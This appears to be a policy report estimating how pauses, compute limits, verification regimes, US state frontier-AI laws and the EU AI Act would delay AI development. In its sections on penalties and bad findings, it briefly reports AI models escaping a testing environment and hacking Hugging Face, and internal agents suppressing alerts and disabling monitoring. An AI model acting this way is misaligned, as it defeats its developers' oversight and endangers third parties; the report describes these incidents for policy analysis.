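With an effective research share of 10%, those 18 months become about 28. But roughly nine of the ten extra months fall in the first half of Gan's capability scale. The second half takes less than four months, compared with about three at full speed. By the halfway point the company has almost 17 times as much compute as at the start, so even a tenth of it is enough for a great deal of research. These figures depend on the assumed square root and on compute continuing to double every six months. Still, limiting research to any fixed share of fast-growing compute will slow a company less and less over time.

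### Only older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project recommends either these floors or a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule slows progress by weakening the feedback in which each model helps to build the next. A nine-month-old model is a poor substitute for a new one if models improve quickly, but if they improve slowly or contribute little to research, it is almost as useful and the rule has little effect.

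In Gan's model, research with the final AI model goes ten times as fast as research with the first, given the same compute. Nine months into a full-speed run, a nine-month-old model would allow about two thirds of the newest one's pace. At the end of the 18 months, a model of that age would allow about 15%. The gap would not grow that wide under the rule, which also slows the arrival of newer models. But the widening gap explains why, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the rule gives faster progress than the compute floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

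The project favors this timing because it expects more capable models to be more dangerous and more useful for safety research. It also expects companies to release models to the public before using them for research, which would give society an early look at them. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might also accept the rule, since they expect it to have little effect.

Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Companies would have a reason to describe the work as something else. They might also pay contractors to do research with the newest public models, so the rule would have to cover contractors. Exceptions for safety research and testing would help those fields but would also make it easier to disguise restricted work as exempt.

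### The same limits with a rival still racing

A late slowdown has a disadvantage if another country ignores it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and never slows down. Gan then estimates the chance that either country's AI fails catastrophically or gets out of control.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger continues until both finish |
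|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with the freed compute going to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and puts 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

The rule on older models makes things worse here than an open race would. It holds the leader back near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to catch up with equally dangerous models. Compute floors cause most of their delay earlier. The AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late may therefore be right only if everyone slows down.

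The percentages deserve little weight, because Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, a figure based on judgment rather than measurement. The first column also assumes that whoever finishes first can make the other country's AI safe. Without that, all the options look bad. The comparison between the two pauses is more informative, because it shows how much of the benefit in the model comes from using the time for safety research.

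### Overhang

While a government forbids training runs above a certain size, companies still buy better chips and researchers still find better methods, so training a forbidden model gets cheaper each month. These unused chips and methods form an *overhang*. As soon as the rule ends, companies can use them in much larger and better runs, and capability rises unusually fast until they have used up the overhang.

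The extra chips a company gains during a halt can alone cancel much of the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that halts capability research for a year and has four times as much compute when it restarts. If it spends half of that on research, as before, it finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month halt delays it by only about five months. It also gets through the second half of the capability scale in about two months instead of three, leaving less time to react to the most capable models.

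Under the same equations, after a year's halt the company could repeat its original course of research, month for month, with one eighth of its compute instead of the original half. If the government lifts the halt but caps capability research at one eighth, the whole year's delay remains, and the company can use the rest of its compute for customers and safety work.

A short, early pause can leave less time later, when preparation is most useful. The essay on slowing AI therefore argues for a cap that starts before that later period, rises slowly, and lasts until preparations are complete. But the overhang may keep growing under such a cap, which would enable more companies and countries to exceed it and increase what each would gain by doing so. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about long international agreements. Its proposal for one includes "mutually assured compute destruction",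 a mechanism to stop the accumulated chips from being used in a very fast race if the agreement collapses.

### Belrose's objections to a pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave overhang as one of her main objections to a pause. Chip performance per dollar had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause, even without better methods. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, models might improve too suddenly for anyone to find and correct one model's faults before a much stronger model arrived. She accepted that lifting the pause gradually would help, but doubted that governments would manage to do so.

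At the rate she gave, chips would improve by only about 15% in six months, so the overhang after a short pause would come mainly from companies buying more chips. They might buy fewer if they couldn't use them for training. According to the essay on slowing AI, several years of weaker demand would also lead chip makers to improve their products more slowly. AI companies are also short of compute, so they could use some of the compute freed up from training to serve customers. The essay doesn't claim much confidence in any of this, because it depends on how the industry would respond.

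Belrose also argued that safety researchers need to test their ideas on capable models. A pause would have left them with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align (make behave as intended) fairly well. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers worried about AI risk had mostly relied on theory and, in her view, achieved little. Some critics replied that good behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't show how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones, and that researchers lacked the tools to find out. If the critics were right, researchers still had plenty to learn from GPT-4.

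The objection has probably become weaker since then, because a halt now would leave researchers with much stronger models. But it is still a problem for Gan's results, because his main calculations assume that a month of safety research is equally useful however capable the available models are. If Belrose is right that research stalls without new models, the pauses in Gan's table reduce the risk by less than he estimates.

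Her third objection was that a pause would drive research, and the researchers who care least about safety, into hidden labs and countries with looser rules. The AI Futures Project's estimates partly answer this. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and a halt would cut off new ones.

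That year would give the United States some room to act alone. A longer pause would need other countries, and Belrose thought the worldwide authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. A treaty under which rivals inspect each other would need less central power, but only if the inspections work.

### Verifying a limit as compute grows

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes verification as showing one party that another is keeping to agreed rules, ideally without revealing either side's important secrets. Verification is easier within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government power, would be enough to enforce its domestic proposals. A foreign government could tamper with its own chips or hide whole data centres, so a treaty would need sturdier equipment, such as devices that record the traffic between chips.

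The parties to a treaty would first have to agree on what to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the treaty can set its threshold in total calculations or in calculations per second, and it must specify the types of chip that inspectors have to track. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. They could measure a data centre's electricity use from outside, which has the advantage of revealing little else, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this alone limits hidden computation only weakly. It works much better if inspectors can also re-run the work that the data centre declared.

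Even good inspections may become inadequate during a long pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their models for 36 months while their stocks of compute keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, rather than six, because it can no longer learn much from the leader as it gets close. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more compute and catches up in 8.6 months. The gap between the two countries' models looks the same throughout the pause, but the leader has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

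To see what this does to a treaty, Gan assigns each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if inspectors discover the programme in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, since (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times per month, the chance that they do so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The rate therefore has to be at least 0.383 / *w*, and it rises as the time to respond gets shorter:

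| Month of the pause in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed to deter it, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, the most they will pay for is an inspection rate of 0.056, which stops being enough shortly before month 19. Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement worthwhile until almost month 32, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Committing to the same safety research and verifying it also helps, because this makes the agreement more valuable to both countries. An agreement is harder to sustain when the rivals are more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and an agreement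 could never begin at the original inspection cost.

These dates come from Gan's illustrative values, so they can't predict how long a real treaty would last. He also sets a modest standard for success. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated would still escape detection about two times in three. A country that feared even one secret breakthrough would want far more inspection.

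The shrinking response time depends less on the chosen values, because it follows from letting compute grow while capability stays fixed. In Gan's model, a treaty that also froze both countries' stocks of compute would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Customers would then have to share the existing chips, and inspectors would have to make sure that neither country was secretly adding more.

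## How disclosure and safety duties take up developers' time

Safety and transparency rules can slow development through the time it takes to comply with them or through what people do in response to the company's disclosures. How much either one delays the next model depends on when it happens in the company's schedule.

### The critical path

The longest chain of dependent steps in a large project, called the *critical path*, sets its finishing date. Suppose a company needs ten weeks for pre-training, then eight for post-training, then two to prepare the launch, for a total of 20 weeks. If its lawyers spend six weeks writing a safety policy during pre-training, the model still comes out after 20 weeks. If a law requires a three-week test of the finished model, and the company waits for the result before preparing the launch, the model comes out after 23 weeks.

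Tasks can also partly overlap. If a task takes *d* weeks and *s* of those weeks can run alongside other necessary work, the task adds *d* − *s* weeks to the schedule. For example, if the company spends two weeks of the three-week test preparing the launch, the test adds one week.

That week doesn't delay the new model's successor as long as employees can use the new model for research in the meantime. Most of the duties below that cause a wait do so just before a release.

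### Money and compute

Safety tests cost money and use chips that could do other work. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander puts the direct cost of testing for dangerous abilities at a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run. But the people he asked at AI labs said that most of the cost of safety rules would be in "complexity, personnel, and delay".

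Research teams at a frontier company compete for chips, so the company often has to wait for them, though it rarely has to wait for money. A test that occupies a thousand chips for a week displaces a week of experiments, unless the chips would have been idle or the company would have run the same test anyway. Losing those experiments delays the next model only if researchers needed something they would have learned from them.

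Some rules cost developers money by burdening their customers. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which, as passed, required yearly impact assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. He expects such duties to deter small organisations from using AI at all. That slows the spread of AI more than its development. The next model would be affected only if the developer lost so many sales that it bought fewer chips.

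### Staff hours and internal decisions

The employees who know a model well enough to describe its risks are often the ones improving it. If compliance took 2% of researchers' time, and their time was what limited progress, development would run 2% slower and a milestone 24 months away would arrive about two weeks late. A company can hire lawyers and technical writers to reduce the time researchers spend on compliance, but someone who understands the model still has to answer their questions.

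Decisions can also take longer. If a risk committee meets every two weeks, a team that needs its approval waits a week on average, even when the discussion takes ten minutes. This delay hardly matters if a company consults the committee only before releases. The waits would add up if every large experiment needed approval, although researchers can usually work on something else in the meantime.

### Waiting for tests, auditors and officials

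Many duties recur on a fixed schedule. A company that must file a summary every three months or hire an auditor once a year can keep training models while it does so. Duties tied to an event are more likely to cause a delay. A test of the finished model can't begin until the model is finished, and if the law requires the result before release, customers get the model later.

Companies can shorten that wait by testing earlier versions during training and repeating only the most important tests at the end. This works less well if the last stage of post-training changes the model's behaviour a lot. A shortage of outside testers would lengthen the wait. A queue for an official's approval is the hardest delay to avoid, because the company can't hire more officials.

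### Vague duties and penalties

A company that doesn't know exactly what a law requires may do more than it has to, or hold off until its lawyers are sure. The uncertainty delays development if a training run or an important experiment has to wait for legal advice, but not if the lawyers are only debating the wording of a document.

By themselves, the fines in the new state laws are too small to make developers much more cautious. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI plans to spend roughly that much on compute every ten minutes in 2026. Older, more general laws may worry developers more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its models broke out of a testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026),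 he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Until the court rules, other developers can't be sure which ways of testing a dangerous model it would consider safe enough. Some may add safeguards, and some may postpone their riskiest tests. An order against OpenAI could also directly restrict its training or testing, which no state law on frontier AI yet does.

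### Bad findings

When a test reveals a serious fault, the company may stop to fix it, as OpenAI did for 11 days in the autumn of 2026. A legal duty to test causes this sort of delay only if the company would otherwise have skipped the test or carried on despite the fault.

Customers and officials can also act on what a company discloses. For example, Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. In October the company reported that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that reads the complaint may decide to publish less, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding information carries a legal risk too.

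A hold on a faulty model can take far more time than the paperwork that revealed the fault. If the hold covers training or internal use, as OpenAI's did, it directly delays further development. Developers can't plan for such a delay because it depends on what the tests find.

### The laws, duty by duty

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and put most of their duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and gives officials more power. The main duties are:

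| Duty | Where | What it touches | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Internal use and release, and training if the framework covers it | Only if the company has promised to stop |
| Publish a report with each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Release | The company may not release without one, but needs nobody's approval |
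| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois, EU | None | No |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | New York, Illinois | Training, internal use and release | On paper, until the company files |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | None | No |
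| Test for and reduce systemic risks | EU | Development and release | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

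The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how a company tests whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from internal use. The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" within the company. A company can write the framework while it trains a model, but following the framework may slow development, because a review before internal use can keep the new model from the researchers who would use it to build the next one.

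The company largely decides how long that takes, since the law sets no minimum standard. If a company promises in its framework to stop training any model that passes a certain test for weapons knowledge, and then keeps training one that does, it breaks the law. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies wary of penalties could therefore make vaguer promises instead of slowing development.

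A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Much of the content is simple, such as the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in the model cards they already publish. The report delays a release only if it is the last thing to be ready, and it doesn't delay training.

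Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The internal use can continue without anyone approving the summary. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The remaining duties, which protect whistleblowers and forbid false statements about risk, take up more of managers' and lawyers' time than researchers'.

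The law lets the attorney general seek fines, but it gives no official the power to stop a model. The only court orders it provides for protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

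California may make SB 53 stricter. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law before the hack, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state recommended new AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These measures could take up more of developers' time than SB 53 does, and an emergency power might let the state stop a model, but the recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the choices officials still have to make under the existing law will affect AI governance well beyond California.

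### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties to publish a framework and to report on each new model are almost the same as California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline puts pressure on the staff handling the incident, but the report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident.

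The act's filing rule need not delay a model's development, although it resembles a direct limit. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new state office and paid its share of the office's costs. This covers training and internal use as well as release. In the statement, the company must list names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and it must renew the statement every two years or when the facts change. The act doesn't require the office to judge whether the model is safe, and a company can file before or during training.

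A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Legislators originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The duties may grow, because the office can consider further reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask for more information after an incident. That would take more staff time, but this power doesn't let the office decide which models a company may train.

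### Illinois' SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, created by SB 315, requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with its framework and disclosure duties. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

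The auditors may see whatever material they reasonably need, including documents that the company published only in part. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and their pay must not depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the company can require them to work on its premises and restrict their notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

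The audit takes staff hours, but the company can release models before, during and after it, and a critical report does not block the next release. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field has roughly a year and a half between the law's passage and the first audits to build up its expertise. If there are still too few auditors in 2028, the reports may be late, but that needn't delay model releases. A company might still choose to postpone a launch until the auditors have finished, especially if it expects an embarrassing result.

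From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also require a disclosure statement like New York's, with the same penalty of $1,000 a day. Companies must renew the statement every year.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties rarely cause delays by themselves, because staff can collect most of the information during training. The copyright policy might cause a delay if a company has to replace data it had planned to use.

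The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Training may continue after the notification. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment against attack.

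The voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a fuller assessment before release. They should also generally use independent outside evaluators. The lighter tests can run alongside training unless the company waits for the results before starting the next stage. The fuller assessment is more likely to delay release because the model is nearly finished by then.

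A company that signs the code also promises to proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria it set beforehand. This promise could require the company to stop, but the company itself decides whether the risks meet the criteria. The act gives the Commission a stronger power. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw it. The company would lose European customers if its model were restricted or withdrawn, but it could still use the model in California to develop the next one.

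### Duties that companies already meet

A law causes delay only if it makes companies do something they wouldn't have done anyway. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Their added work is mainly filling gaps, checking the text with lawyers and meeting deadlines. A company that had never written a framework has more to do.

If a company already does everything the law demands, the law takes up little extra time but also does little to make the company's models safer. The law can still force less careful rivals to catch up, and make it harder for the company to quietly drop its practices when competition gets tougher.

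### Rules that may speed development up

Alexander argues that nobody can yet tell whether safety rules would slow the United States down or speed it up relative to China, partly because security measures that keep a dangerous model from hacking its way out of a data centre also protect against hacking by foreign spies. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models. Safety advocates also want location tags on chips, which would make smuggling easier to stop.

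Preventing model theft helps the American lead mainly by slowing China, since it doesn't help a company build its next model sooner. Security can also slow a company's own researchers if they need permission to access the model or have to work in isolated systems. California's law lets each company describe its own practices, so it may not add much protection where security is weak.

Alexander's other main reason is that small rules now could prevent larger ones later. He thinks governments overreact after a catastrophe, and he compares the likely effect of an AI accident to the effect of the 11 September 2001 attacks on aviation. Even a company that cares only about speed could accept a rule for this reason. If an accident would cause a six-month halt, a rule that takes up one week would make up for that time on average by lowering the chance of such an accident by about four percentage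 points, because one week is about 4% of 26 weeks.

The Hugging Face hack supports one part of this argument, that accidents lead to demands for tougher rules. OpenAI went from opposing SB 53 to asking for a stricter version, and within four months of the hack it faced a lawsuit that could change how it tests its models. But the argument also depends on rules reducing accidents, and a duty to publish reports may not do that. SB 53 was already law and did not prevent the hack.

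Shared standards could save time as well. New York adopted California's revenue threshold when it amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois used largely the same template, so a company can probably write one framework for all three states with small changes. California and New York may also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, which would spare developers some duplicate work. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have gone further and accepted a company's agreement to follow EU safety requirements. Common rules like these take less time to follow than a different law in every state, but more than no law at all.

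### Incident reports and liability

Incident reporting hardly slows AI development. Some writers on AI policy hold that it doesn't slow development at all, and that governments can also make liability clearer without slowing it. Developers report a few short items after the event and don't need permission to continue. Investigating the incident may take engineers away from their work for days, but a sensible company would investigate a serious incident anyway. Any long delay would come from what the company or the state did with the findings.

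Clearer liability could shorten development or lengthen it. If a company knows which precautions a court will accept, it can take them and move on, instead of waiting for legal advice or for the outcome of someone else's trial. But a clear law can still give developers good reason to go slowly, for example by making them pay for all the harm their models cause. The same Illinois bill could avoid this by freeing a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. This would let companies move faster, partly because they would have less reason to be careful.

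## How much delay safety rules cause

No published study measures how much later a frontier model arrived because of a safety law. Most available figures estimate compliance costs, which are easier to work out than when the model would have arrived without the law. To convert these figures into a delay, we need to know how much a given amount of compliance spending sets back a release.

### Alexander's estimate of 1%

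Scott Alexander made a simple estimate of what safety rules cost in a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay on the race with China. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself. He thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most 0.1% as much as training. The lab employees he consulted suggested 1% of training costs, to cover complexity, staff and delay. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the rules that safety advocates would ask for next, mainly outside audits and location tracking for chips.

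By Alexander's count, the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If safety rules made training 2% more expensive, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten. Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a drop from 10 to 9.8 cuts that lead by just under 1%, or three to six days. He pointed out that selling China advanced chips could shrink the advantage to about twofold.

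The forecast cost of GPT-6 now looks far too high. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, in its largest training run ever. As a rough illustration, running 100,000 chips for three months at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $650 million, and running them for nine months would cost about $2 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and its forecast for late 2027 is $1–3 billion per model. Those figures rest partly on a consultancy's estimates, but they fit Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a final run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027.

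Alexander's figure is closer to the price of a data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates that price from the cost of a training run. It cites reports of a $100 billion "Stargate" cluster for the GPT-5 and GPT-6 generations of hardware, whereas the run that trained GPT-4 cost about $41 million. A company can use a cluster for many training runs and for serving customers, so counting its whole price as the cost of one model would be wrong.

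$25 million is 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, not 0.1%. If the tenfold allowance for complexity and delay applied to the dollar amount, the total would be $250 million, a quarter of the cost of the run. But a final run is only a small part of what a company spends on research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more of this went on training, research and internal use. At that rate, $250 million a year would be about 2% of spending on research compute. Alexander's 1% therefore holds fairly well despite his mistake about GPT-6, at least as an order of magnitude. He doesn't say whether the people he asked had a percentage or a sum of money in mind, which would affect the estimate.

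The 2% share may also fall. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's has been growing threefold a year. A testing budget would have to grow just as fast to stay at 2%. Tests get longer as models can do more, but an evaluation team doesn't obviously need to quadruple every year.

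The $25 million figure is uncertain. An earlier estimate in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) is about a hundred times lower. Wilson, who wanted Congress to make testing mandatory, thought a company could run a high-quality set of evaluations for about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. The $235,000 covers one set of tests for one model, whereas Alexander counted the yearly budgets of two organisations.

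### Krishnan's reply about friction

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. He argues that safety work would cost 1–2% only if a company could keep it strictly separate from everything else, which no organisation can. Extra checks add "coordination friction", so the company tries fewer ideas in a given time. For example, he estimates that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and believes it slows the business by far more than that, although Facebook presumably thinks the protection is worth it. He also expects compliance work to put off the brilliant young researchers the labs want to hire. One commenter doubted this, because the strong researchers he knew wanted advanced AI to be built with care, and many had moved to Anthropic.

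Alexander answered that he had already counted the friction. His direct estimate was 0.1%, and he had multiplied it by ten because lab employees told him that complexity, staff and delay were most of the cost. Krishnan was willing to accept 1–2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said the two of them were modelling different things. Alexander treated friction as a tax, while Krishnan thought of it as a limit on how fast an organisation can move, which might have little to do with how much the rules cost.

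Krishnan does not measure the slowdown at Facebook, and most of Facebook's lawyers presumably work on contracts and court cases that don't hold up product teams. Alexander's tenfold allowance comes from a few unnamed employees, who were asked about cost rather than delay. Neither specifies how often a researcher would have to stop and wait.

### Turning a cost into days

Suppose that compliance makes a training run more expensive by a fraction *x*, that the company has a fixed budget, and that the compute it can afford grows by a factor *g* each year. The company can then afford a run of a given size later than it otherwise would, by 365 × ln(1 + *x*) / ln *g* days. The table is an illustration of this formula and not a forecast:

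| Extra cost of training | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year | Delay if compute grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 32 days |
| 25% | 51 days | 74 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 230 days |

Higher training costs cause little delay because compute grows so fast. Even a rule that doubled the price of training would set a company back by only five to eight months. The delay also doesn't grow with each new model, as long as the percentage increase in cost stays the same. A company that pays 10% more for every training run stays about three weeks behind where it would have been.

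The formula probably overstates the effect of spending on salaries, because AI companies are shorter on chips than on money. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent revenue to computing capacity it bought 12–18 months earlier. A company in that position can't use money saved on salaries to get more chips this year.

How much a mandatory wait slows development depends on whether it holds up work on the next model. Suppose a company takes 180 days to develop each model and needs that model to start on the next. If a rule adds an unavoidable 30-day wait, each cycle takes 210 days, which is 17% longer. After four cycles the company is 120 days late, and the delay keeps growing. If the wait applies only to the release, and researchers already have the model, it may not delay development at all.

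If five people spend the 30-day wait checking the model, their salaries come to perhaps $200,000, far below 1% of any frontier training budget. This example is the strongest support for Krishnan's view that a large slowdown may not show up in a budget. Even a two-day delay would exceed Alexander's estimate, since 1% of a 180-day cycle is 1.8 days. An approval that holds up the critical path for a week would lengthen the cycle by about 4%.

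However, the American state laws contain few such waits, so they seem more likely to cause delays of days than of months, unless a company's own review is slow or a test reveals a serious fault. Krishnan's objection would be much stronger against a law that required outside approval before each stage of development.

### What European estimates cover

The European Union has produced the most official figures, but nearly all of them concern a different kind of product: "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students. The Commission mainly had these in mind when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with perhaps another 2–5% for verification. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk and the rest to have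 no compulsory costs.

A higher figure, 17%, became better known. It came from a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The Center for Data Innovation applied it to all spending on AI and concluded that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and that even for these the full 17% applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the estimate as "up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system", without saying that this upper limit is only for high-risk systems.

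Much of the cost in the CEPS study is fixed. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. That is a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees, whereas Anthropic, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, took in €330,000 about every six minutes.

When the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it estimated in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that compliance and verification would cost 34% more if the rules took effect before the technical standards were ready, adding €68–204 million a year across the EU. The 34% comes from a survey in which a fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by over 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting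 no increase. Excluding them raises it to about 57%. Respondents were predicting their costs under rules that did not yet apply, so the survey is evidence of what companies expect vague duties to cost rather than what they pay.

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The non-profit, which favoured stricter rules, analysed a demanding European Parliament draft that never became law in that form. For a model trained with 10^26 calculations, it estimated about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, which together made up 0.07% of the total investment. For a model a hundred times smaller, the share was 1.34%, because investment falls much faster than compliance costs.

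The Future Society counted purchases of chips and other hardware as part of the investment, which lowers the percentages. For GPT-4, it estimated an investment of €457 million and compliance costs of about €1 million, or 0.22%. Estimates for the training run alone range from $41 million to $78 million, and the same €1 million would still be a modest 1% to 3% of that.

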